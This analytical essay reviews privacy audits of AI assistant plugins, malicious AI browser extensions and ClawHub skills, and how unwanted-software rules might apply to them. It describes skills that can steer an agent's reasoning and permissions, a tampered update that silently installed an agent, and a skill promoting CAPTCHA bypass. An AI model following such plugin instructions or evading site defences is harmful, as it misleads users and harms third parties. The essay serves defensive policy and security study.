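A skill's author could try to excuse almost anything by writing a broad description. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule for credentials, information that another person has shared in confidence, and the special categories of data in EU law, such as health records. This data must stay on the user's computer unless the skill's files require the user's consent before sending it. The researchers chose this rule themselves, and the law does not require it.

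### What SkillPrivus found

The researchers collected 726 skills from ClawHub, SkillsMP and several other sources. Screening removed 118, and another 45 had malformed files that the tool could not fully analyse. In the remaining 563, the tool extracted 22,158 data moves and flagged 2,144 of them (9.7%). It flagged at least one move in 307 skills (54.5% of the 563, or about 42% of the 726 collected).

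In 54% of the flagged moves, the problem was the type of data, usually because the skill handled data that its description didn't cover. In another 34%, the problem was the recipient, as with an Apple Health skill that sends questions to a company its description never names. Only 3% involved inferring something new about a person.

Three doctoral students independently judged 311 moves from 21 of the skills. SkillPrivus's judgments matched theirs 83.2% of the time, almost as often as the students' judgments matched one another's (83.4%). But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.35 between the tool and the students and 0.48 among the students.

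Kappa is low because most moves are appropriate, so two people would often agree even if they were guessing. Suppose each of them calls 85% of moves appropriate, choosing at random. They would both say "appropriate" for 72.25% of moves (0.85 × 0.85) and both say "violation" for 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree on 74.5%. Agreement of 83.2% is only a modest improvement on that:

(0.832 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.34

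The 85% is illustrative, but the kappa it gives is close to the published one. A program that approved every move would agree 85% of the time with a person who approved 85% of them, yet it would find no violations. The 83.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well SkillPrivus finds violations, and by the chance-corrected measure the tool did noticeably worse than the students. The students also judged only moves that the tool had already extracted, so the test does not show how many moves it missed.

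Small error rates matter here because the average skill had 39 moves, and one flagged move was enough for a skill to be counted. If the tool wrongly flagged 2% of harmless moves, and these errors were spread evenly, about 55% of skills would get a flag even if all their moves were harmless. The observed flags were more concentrated, at about seven per flagged skill, so random error is unlikely to explain all of them.

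Some of the flags look mistaken. The tool flagged a skill for managing Zoom meetings because it sent login credentials to Zoom, which the skill presumably has to do. Security scanners raise the same false alarm when a skill uses its own API key. The tool also flagged the Zoom skill for saving details about meeting participants to a file, and that flag was better justified.

The results also depend on which language model is used. The researchers tested two models on 37 skills that NVIDIA had already scanned for security problems and signed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the main study, flagged 7.26% of moves and at least one move in 24 skills. GPT-5 flagged 2.66% of moves and at least one move in 18 skills. The two models agreed on only 15 of the flagged skills. A security check does not settle whether a skill respects privacy, but the 54.5% is better read as the share of skills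 that merit further review than as the share that violate privacy.

The tool can flag a practice that the description openly mentions, so Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that the descriptions understated what most of these skills do.

### Audits of GPT Actions from 2024

Earlier audits covered Actions, which connect custom GPTs to outside services. The audit data is now mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and has written new rules for plugins. But the audits cover thousands of products and compare the data each one collected with what its privacy policy disclosed.

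For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) downloaded 119,274 GPTs in May 2024 and found 4,592 Actions in them. Developers had to describe each item of data an Action would receive, and the researchers used a language model to sort these descriptions into 145 types. About half of the Actions collected at least five items, and a fifth collected ten or more.

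Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had an Action that collected passwords, API keys or other credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. One task manager asked for a username and password, supposedly for OAuth, a login method designed so that users do not have to share their passwords.

Only 5.8% of Actions had a privacy policy that covered everything they collected. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a single false mismatch was enough to fail an Action. A manual check of a sample found that about 13% of the mismatches the software reported were wrong, in some cases because it had failed to recognise a paraphrase, such as "sex" for "gender".

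However, many privacy policies were useless. Among those that several Actions shared, 27% were empty and 5% were OpenAI's own policy. A few were just a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records visits to a page.

In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) studied 5,286 GPTs, some of them from an April 2024 download. About 35% of the 44,102 data fields could carry personal or sensitive information. A third of those held only web addresses or language settings, but 5,083 could carry a user's whole message or conversation, and 779 were for passwords.

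The researchers judged disclosure complete for 15% of the GPTs, partial for 42.7% and broken for 37.9%. They could not assess the rest, whose policies were not in English. The 15% figure makes disclosure look better than it was. According to the paper's breakdown by data type, at most 42 of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure requested any personal data. The others seem to have passed because they had nothing personal to disclose.

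Some of this was probably carelessness. One developer collected the user's original request and asked for names to be replaced with asterisks, apparently expecting ChatGPT to do it, but Carrillo and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not remove such details. Wu and colleagues found that about 2% of GPTs with Actions still contained a sample Action from OpenAI's setup page, probably left in by accident.

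*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found far less unnecessary data collection. Of 1,568 GPTs that used outside services, 738 collected users' queries, but only 8 collected personal details, such as email addresses, that their functions did not need. The four audits' results differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Audit | What counted | Result |
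|---|---|---|
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | At least one questionable data move | 54.5% of 563 skills |
| Wu and colleagues | Privacy policy covered all data collected | 5.8% of Actions |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Privacy policy covered all personal data sent | 15% of 5,286 GPTs |
| Wei and colleagues | Collected personal details that the function did not need | 0.5% of 1,568 GPTs |

Poor privacy policies are much more common than proven over-collection. Passing or failing the disclosure test does not show whether a plugin collects more data than it needs.

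### Plugins that advertise

Advertising gives developers a reason to collect more data than a task needs. Wu and colleagues tested Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT with two Actions. One looked up recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from the advertising company Adzedek, received the user's entire query, including health details that the recipe search did not need.

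This closely resembles bundled adware. The user wanted recipes, and the developer added an advertising service that ChatGPT's interface did not show. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs that had Actions. It collected keywords from conversations and, because it was in many GPTs, could have tracked the same person across them. OpenAI had recently lifted its restrictions on ads in custom GPTs, but it bans ads in its current plugin directory.

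Browser extensions have also brought back commissions for installing other software. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes a fake version of the Photoroom photo editor. As soon as a person installed it, a page appeared with a false warning that their version of Chrome did not support the extension and a button to download the Opera GX browser. Tracking codes in the link indicated that the extension's operator would earn a commission for each installation. The researchers found at least 68 similar extensions.

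Pay-per-install networks had also distributed Opera in 2015. In this case the AI-themed extension was bait for a conventional program that distributors were paid to install, so it is still unclear whether anyone pays them to spread AI plugins themselves.

None of these audits tested whether a plugin's instructions made an assistant favour the plugin author's products. A tool like SkillPrivus, which tracks data, would miss such a plugin if it collected none. To detect slanted answers, researchers would have to ask an assistant the same questions with and without the plugin.

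### AI browser extensions

In 2025 Vekaria and others published an audit of browser extensions that act as AI assistants. According to *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), the audit's main result was that the extensions shared the content of web pages, users' prompts and identifying data with third-party trackers.

Jazlan and colleagues then tested 20 chatbot websites without any plugins, entering the prompt "pregnancy test near me" in each. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company, and three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. Anthropic's Claude sent the user's name, email address and a keyword from the prompt to the company that runs its customer support chat, though Anthropic's privacy policy describes such sharing.

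The test used only one prompt per chatbot, but it shows that common practice is a poor guide to what users would accept. If a host platform labels a plugin as unwanted for sending conversation details to an outside service, the plugin's developer can ask why the same rule does not apply to the platform's own website.

Security companies have reported more serious cases. Seetharam and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks searched 5,551 extensions that mentioned AI and had appeared between January and mid-September 2025, and found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported before. The company's threat research team, Unit 42, later reported 18 high-risk AI extensions to Google, which removed some and warned the owners of others about policy violations.

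The researchers treat all of these extensions as malicious, but their evidence suggests a distinction between extensions that lied about who made them or what they did and those that provided the advertised service but took too much data or authority.

| Extension | What it offered | What else it did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic AI | Email replies and summaries | Sent the contents of opened emails to its server | Intrusive, malice unproven |
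| Reverse Recruiting | Help with job applications | Sent users' API keys for AI services to its developer | Intrusive, malice unproven |
| Huiyi | Translation | Monitored web requests and could redirect traffic | Intrusive, with dangerous powers |
| Chat AI for Chrome | AI answers from the address bar | Replaced the default search engine and restored a tracking cookie after users deleted it | Intrusive, like an old toolbar |
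| Perplexity Search | Searches on Perplexity | Posed as Perplexity's product and captured prompts on the way | Malicious |
| Chrome MCP Server | Browser control with "100% local processing" | Let a remote server control the browser | Malicious |

Supersonic AI is the hardest of these to classify. When researchers opened an email containing a login code in a test, the extension immediately uploaded the email to its server because it summarised every email automatically. Anyone who controlled the server could have used that code. But an assistant that writes summaries on a remote server has to send the emails there, and neither report shows that the developer misused them. The classification depends on whether users knew that the extension would process every email they opened.

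Reverse Recruiting raises a similar question about API keys, which let it use AI services at the user's expense. The developer may have needed the keys to run the service, but users might reasonably have expected their keys to stay in the browser, and the developer could now use them for anything.

An extension can also move from one group to the other. An unofficial DeepSeek assistant had two harmless versions before an update made it contact a known malicious server. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* describes another extension that sent data to outside servers in one phase and silently opened browser tabs in another. Urban VPN Proxy technically disclosed that it collected AI conversations, so it is better described as intrusive than as malicious.

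### Software that users did not request

One of the reports, by Seetharam and colleagues, mentions potentially unwanted programs by name. They found an extension called Pokemon Cursor, which changed the mouse pointer's appearance and had no connection with AI or the coding assistant Cursor. Its "Get More Cursors" button led people to a page promoting Better Search, an extension with a reputation for inserting advertisements and redirecting searches. The campaign involved 75 extensions.

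This is bundling in two stages. The first extension worked as advertised, and people still had to agree to install the second, Better Search. An antivirus company could reasonably label Better Search a PUP, but it would also need a rule for the extension that led people to it. Sunbelt had the same difficulty with ClockSync in 2005.

A more serious incident in early 2026 involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. Krebs on Security (2026), citing the security firm grith.ai, reported that an attacker had tampered with an official Cline update. Thousands of computers then received a copy of OpenClaw with full system access, without their owners' consent.

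The attack was malicious, but many people install OpenClaw on purpose. Flagging the program would therefore be wrong for most of its users, while clearing it would miss what happened to Cline's users. The incident supports treating silently installed AI agents and plugins as malware, as antivirus companies usually do with PUPs, and recording how each copy was installed as well as what it is.

### What incident reports cannot show

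None of these reports can establish how common intrusive plugins are. Security companies tend to publish the most striking cases, and both Palo Alto Networks and Netskope sell products that block harmful extensions. Supersonic AI and Chat AI for Chrome appear in both Palo Alto Networks publications, so adding the totals would count them twice.

The closest thing to a rate is 2.8%, or 154 malicious extensions among 5,551. But Seetharam and colleagues chose which extensions to review by hand based on warning signs, such as hidden code and contact with suspicious websites. An extension that openly collected too much data might not have shown any of these. They also had no separate category for intrusive extensions, so the 2.8% includes both impostors and products like Supersonic AI.

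The number of extensions is a poor measure of how many people they affected. Supersonic AI had 26 users when Seetharam and colleagues examined it, and the DeepSeek imitation had about 350, while Urban VPN Proxy had more than seven million.

The reports are also skewed toward software that outsiders can inspect. Seetharam and colleagues could show how the DeepSeek imitation had changed because an independent website had kept its earlier versions. A remote connector's code runs on its owner's server, so outsiders usually cannot compare its versions. The small number of published incidents involving connectors is therefore weak evidence that they behave better than extensions.

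## PUP rules applied to real AI plugins

Four skills have enough published detail to apply the PUP rules to them directly. Koc and colleagues describe three, and Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues audited the fourth. No antivirus company or regulator is known to have ruled on any of them, so the middle three columns of the table are inferences from the companies' written rules and the FTC's three principles. The last column gives ClawHub's verdicts.

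| Skill | McAfee and Google | Microsoft's PUA categories | FTC principles | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Health | Nearly passes | Unclear under "bundling software" | Probably no violation | "Suspicious", later "Pass" |
| Granola | Passes on consent, with a gap on removal | No clear match | No violation | "Suspicious", later "Pass" |
| Roku | Fails on disclosure | No clear match | Probably too little harm for a case | "Suspicious" |
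| browse | Almost silent | No match | Silent | "Malicious" |

### Apple Health: a company missing from the description

The Apple Health skill offers to let people "talk to your Apple Health data". It sends their questions to a company called Transition, which the skill's one-line description does not name. However, the instructions in ClawHub's *Apple Health Skill* say that Transition powers the skill, and tell the user to download Transition's app, give it access to Apple Health and generate an API key. Without that key, the skill can only suggest a random workout, so users have to deal with Transition before the skill can answer a question about their heart rate.

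The case against the skill is weaker than the audit suggests. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' tool flagged 11 of the skill's 25 data moves, but six of those just send Transition's own key back to Transition. The tool recorded the user's consent as "unknown" for all 11, although the setup steps ask the user to grant access.

The audit also seems too favorable in its Privacy Card, which states that reading the health data "stays on your machine". The instructions on ClawHub contain no step that reads health records on the user's computer. Transition's app syncs the records, and the assistant then queries Transition's server.

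Google's rules require a plain explanation of what data the software sends and why, and the full listing nearly gives one. McAfee lets a product obtain consent on its web page but also requires an easily accessible privacy policy. The skill's instructions link only to Transition's home page.

Microsoft's bundling category is harder to apply because the listing does not show whether the publisher, "nftechie", is part of Transition. If it is not, the skill could count as a bundle under a literal reading, even though it would be useless without the app. Many skills rely on someone else's app or code package, so the same reading could cover a large share of any registry.

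Under the FTC's test for deception, an omission matters if it is likely to affect people's choices. Users would almost certainly notice that Transition is involved, but they might not realise that its "AI coach" answers their health questions instead of their own assistant. They also might not realise that Transition apparently stores their chats, since they can retrieve past ones from its server. These omissions are the best argument for a violation, and the publisher could address them by adding a sentence to the description.

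An earlier ClawHub scan rated the skill "suspicious" with high confidence, mainly because its metadata did not declare the API key. A later ClawHub review found that the skill matched its purpose and reported that all 66 antivirus engines had cleared it. The listing then showed "Pass". The publisher had released only one version, so both ratings applied to the same version of the skill.

### Granola: the maximum risk score and no violation

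Granola is an app that keeps transcripts and notes of meetings. The skill copies them from Granola's servers to a folder on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave the skill a risk score of 100 out of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean.

The score is high because the skill can reach the meeting records in the user's account, using the login token that the Granola app has saved on the computer. The instructions disclose the token, the folder and an optional scheduled job that repeats the copying every six hours.

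The scan in ClawHub's *Granola Meeting Transcripts* rated the skill "suspicious", partly because the instructions did not show what the copying script did with the token. A ClawHub audit dated May 13, 2026, resolved this doubt by examining the script. It found that the script contacted only Granola's own service, and it passed the skill.

The skill does well under the PUP rules. McAfee requires informed consent before software uses credentials, and the skill's instructions explain that use. The FTC would have little to object to, because the user wants the notes copied.

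Removing the skill is less straightforward. The instructions explain how to add the scheduled job but not how to delete it, so a user who removed only the skill's folder could leave the job behind. Under Google's rules, no part of a program may keep running after removal. The transcripts would also remain, though many users would want to keep them.

The bigger gap concerns the other people in the meetings. McAfee requires consent from "all impacted users" for passwords, biometrics and other credentials, but only the user's consent for other personal information. A colleague who agreed to let Granola record a call may not have agreed to a second copy that an AI assistant can search.

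The rules in Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' tool flag a skill that copies what another person has said in confidence into a new, lasting file. The tool would therefore probably flag some of Granola's transcripts, even though the skill's owner understood and wanted everything the skill did.

### Roku: hidden controls that may never run

The Roku skill controls a TV streaming device. Its description covers typed commands and a small web service on the user's own computer. ClawHub's *roku* reports that the package also contains scripts for controlling the device through the messaging app Telegram and through a named pipe, a channel for passing data between programs on the same computer. Other programs may be able to write to the pipe.

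According to an earlier ClawHub scan, the Telegram script stops unless the user supplies a Telegram bot token. The scan also found that the tool was described as written in TypeScript, but the packaged scripts were in Python. The Python scripts may be left over from an older version, though nothing in the listing confirms this. Koc and colleagues note that the publisher is a known OpenClaw maintainer and attribute the problem to poor disclosure, not malice.

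Google requires an installer to describe every significant function, and the skill fails that test if remote control through Telegram is significant. McAfee forbids software from accepting remote commands without the user's informed consent. A user could learn what the token does only by reading the script, so supplying it looks like consent but may not be informed consent.

None of Microsoft's PUA categories clearly fits the unprotected pipe. Microsoft's separate "vulnerable software" category covers programs with flaws an attacker could exploit, including flaws the developer introduced by accident. That category fits much better than a PUA label, which would group the pipe's author with adware sellers.

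The vendor rules and the law lead to different results here. In its spyware cases, the FTC considered whether consumers knew about the installation, how much harm the software caused and how hard it was to uninstall. An intruder could use these scripts to press buttons on someone's television or open an app. Disclosure was clearly poor, but the harm is probably too small to justify a federal case.

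### browse: possible harm to other people

The browse skill automates a web browser. It also promotes ways to get past bot checks, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Its methods include routing traffic through home internet connections. Another catalogue, skills.sh, has a skill with the same name but more ordinary aims. Its *Browser Automation & Functions Skill* lists automating a task on a website, collecting data from it and running the job on a schedule.

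Koc and colleagues compared this skill to PUAs, but the PUP rules barely cover harm to websites. McAfee's rules protect outsiders in a few situations, such as when software defeats another program's licence checks or helps flood a network with traffic, but they don't mention bot checks. Microsoft's "evasion software" category, which Koc and colleagues cite, covers programs that hide from security products, not those that get past a website's defences. The FTC's principles protect the computer's owner, who chose this tool.

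OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub list CAPTCHA bypass and anti-bot evasion under "Not okay", which is reason enough to remove the skill. But breaking those rules is a poor reason to call the skill "malicious", which most people would take as a warning about their own safety. "Not allowed on ClawHub" would be more accurate and, after the *Enigma* rulings, probably safer legally.

The registry has also treated similar skills differently. ClawHub's *Browserbase Persist with captcha* (2026) gives only a "Warn" result to a skill that can bypass CAPTCHAs and records logged-in browsing by default. That recording may worry the person installing the skill more than anything Koc and colleagues report about browse.

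### How the model affects a skill's behaviour

A toolbar ran whenever the browser was open, whereas the model uses a skill's description to decide when to load it. A developer who writes a broader description may therefore receive more data. A person with the Apple Health skill might ask whether to take a rest day and not realise that the question will go to Transition. The skill's tips instruct the assistant to use Transition's coach as its "primary interface".

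However, many older programs also started without a fresh decision by the user. Microsoft's rules require such software to show clearly when it is active. A host platform could display a skill's name and where any data would go, which would make the difference much less important. For health data, the notice would have to appear before the assistant sent anything, since the user could not take the data back.

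A skill's behaviour also depends on how the model interprets its text. Jin and colleagues describe how a third-party skill can influence an agent's reasoning and permissions, and how saved sessions let one exchange shape later ones. Two people could therefore install the same skill and see different behaviour. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three scanners they studied fully observes what happens when a skill runs. They consider testing in an isolated environment the most accurate method, but one that takes too many resources to do easily for a whole registry.

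The best reply is that the most important facts are often fixed in the files. Every authenticated command in the Apple Health skill names the same server, whichever model reads it. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' comparison of two auditing models offers some support. The two models ranked 37 skills in nearly the same order by number of data moves, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was only 0.45 for the number of flagged moves.

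The two models thus agreed much more about how much data handling each skill contained than about what was inappropriate. They were auditing the skills, not running them, so the result does not show that they would behave alike as assistants. It does support using labels that state facts, since reviewers should agree more often on whether a skill "sends health questions to Transition" than on whether it is "suspicious".

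### Changes on a remote server

A registry can approve a skill whose important work happens outside the skill's files. If Transition began to keep health questions for longer or share them with an advertiser, the Apple Health skill's files would not change, so the 66 clean antivirus results would not reveal the new practice.

Voice assistants had this problem earlier. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

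PUPs also changed remotely, since adware fetched its advertisements from servers and many programs updated themselves. Google's PUP policy requires software to announce updates and let users approve significant ones. A host platform could apply the same rule to connectors.

The PUP rule carries over to plugins here, but the method of enforcing it mostly does not, because it is hard to check whether the owner complies. When an adware company changed its program, a new file usually reached the customer's computer, where a scanner could examine it. A host could send test requests to a connector and compare the answers over time, but it could not see how long the owner kept the data or who else received it.

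A skill's local files can also go unreviewed. In its later review of the Apple Health skill, ClawHub notes that the README suggests downloading a copy from GitHub, which might differ from the version ClawHub examined.

### Harm that users do not notice

Pop-ups and hijacked home pages annoyed people, and companies such as Malwarebytes took their complaints into account. But a plugin can do its task properly while sending data somewhere unexpected, so its users may see no reason to complain. By May 2026 the Apple Health skill had 3,672 downloads, three stars and no comments.

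Security companies did not rely on complaints alone. Google extended its policy to more apps that collected personal data and applied the requirements both inside and outside its official store, according to eWeek's *Google Safe Browsing Tool to Warn About Unwanted User Data Collection*. Developers could request only data that an app's existing features needed. An examiner can test for violations of these requirements before any user complains.

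This reply works for data that leaves the computer, because someone can find the destination in the code or the network traffic. It works less well for what the recipient then does with the data. Evidence of that is more likely to come from an employee, a data breach or a regulator with the power to demand documents.

Registries can also ask users to report problems that can be spotted before any harm occurs. OpenClaw, for example, invites reports of misleading metadata and undeclared credentials. Few ordinary users will check for these, but one capable reader could alert everyone else.

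### A host platform's power to refuse

Antivirus companies mostly found PUPs after someone had downloaded them. One could argue that a host platform needs no middle category, because it can reject bad plugins and list the rest.

Google's experience with Android suggests that a category for unwanted software is useful even to a company that controls its own app store. Google extended its Unwanted Software Policy to mobile apps and acts against code that breaks it. The category gives Google a stated reason to act against apps that are deceptive or intrusive but are not malware.

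Refusal also works only if the platform recognises the problem. Bitdefender Labs estimated, according to Unit 42, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks carried malicious code. That figure comes from an early wave of attacks and does not describe the registry today, but it shows how much can get through when a platform that can refuse skills screens them poorly.

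A registry's refusal also applies only to that registry. SkillsMP's *Browser Automation* lists a skill that offers to solve CAPTCHAs automatically and route traffic through home connections, similar to the one ClawHub called malicious. A label that other platforms could read would have a wider effect than a private decision to delist.

Even so, host platforms can limit what a plugin can access while it runs, whereas antivirus companies usually had to either leave a program alone or block it.

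### Three designs for plugin rules

Host platforms and regulators could create a middle category for grey-area plugins, require narrower permissions and clear data disclosures, or act only against harmful conduct. The table gives the likely effect of each approach on the four skills. All entries are inferences.

| Skill | Middle category | Narrower permissions and data disclosures | Enforcement against conduct |
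|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Health | No label once the description names Transition | Installation screen names Transition, and the skill can contact only its server | No action unless someone misleads users or misuses their data |
| Granola | No label, but an advisory about meeting records | Access to one token, one server and one folder, with separate approval for the schedule | No action |
| Roku | Label until the author describes or removes the extra controls | Telegram and the pipe stay blocked unless declared | Probably no action |
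| browse | Poor fit, because the harm falls on websites | Little effect, because ordinary browsing needs similar access | Removal under the registry's rules |

A middle category is most useful for the Roku skill. With a specific label, users would learn about the hidden controls and the author would have an easy way to get the label removed. The harm to honest developers comes from mistakes and vague findings. The Apple Health and Granola skills were both labeled "suspicious" and later passed without a new version.

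A label may hurt plugin authors more than it hurt PUP sellers. Malwarebytes observes that most publishers of potentially unwanted software are not hobbyists, but many people who share free skills probably are. Hobbyists have less time to contest a label and less money at stake.

Registries can reduce this burden. OpenClaw lets owners request a new scan and, in some cases, appeal by explaining what they changed or why the flag is wrong. ClawHub also documents a tool that lets developers run the registry's checks themselves. In the documentation's sample result, a skill that summarises spreadsheet files gets a risk score of 31 and the recommendation "CAUTION", so even developers of simple tools should expect to have to address some findings.

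Narrower permissions would have prevented the Roku problem without accusing anyone. The script could not have contacted Telegram unless its author had declared it. The Apple Health developer would need to declare one key and one server, which would take a few minutes.

Host platforms would have much more work to do, because they would have to isolate skills from the agent before a declaration could limit what a skill can do. Unit 42 warns that no such isolation exists, so skills currently run with the agent's full authority.

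Some permissions are also outside the platform's control. The platform could stop the Granola script from sending the login token elsewhere, but the token would still give access to the user's meeting records. Only Granola could issue a key limited to, say, a single meeting. A list of approved websites would severely limit a browsing tool, since its users often do not know in advance which sites a task will require. Restricting where a plugin sends data directly does not control what the recipient does with it, so Transition could still pass the data on.

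The argument for **enforcement against conduct** goes back to at least 2004, when the FTC reported that some panelists at its spyware workshop preferred to focus on the harm from misused software, because a broad definition of spyware might catch legitimate programs. This design burdens honest developers the least, since nobody labels a skill merely for being powerful.

Regulatory enforcement also gives users the least help before something goes wrong. People installing the Apple Health, Granola or Roku skills would learn nothing from a regulator that had no reason to act. If one of those developers later misused users' data, those users might wait years for a remedy, as Zango's users did. A registry can act much faster than a regulator, as the browse case shows, but only against conduct that its rules already forbid.

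### Combining the designs

The three designs fit together fairly well because permissions produce evidence that the other two depend on. Suppose the Roku skill tried to contact Telegram without declaring the connection. The platform would block the connection and record the attempt. A label could then state what the skill had tried to do, and the author could fix the skill. If the same publisher kept adding undeclared connections to other skills, the records would support a ban or a complaint to a regulator.

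With this arrangement, ClawHub could also narrow the middle category to skills that behave differently from their declarations. Granola would then get a plain statement that it copies meeting records, without any suggestion that its author had done something wrong.

But if the designs are combined, a developer who lists every recipient on the installation screen is harder to accuse of deception, even if the plugin takes far more data than it needs. Adware sellers used licence agreements in much the same way, though less openly. Disclosure rules would therefore need a separate limit on what a plugin may collect, and someone would have to decide how much data each task requires. That decision can be hard. The students in Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' study often disagreed about borderline data transfers.
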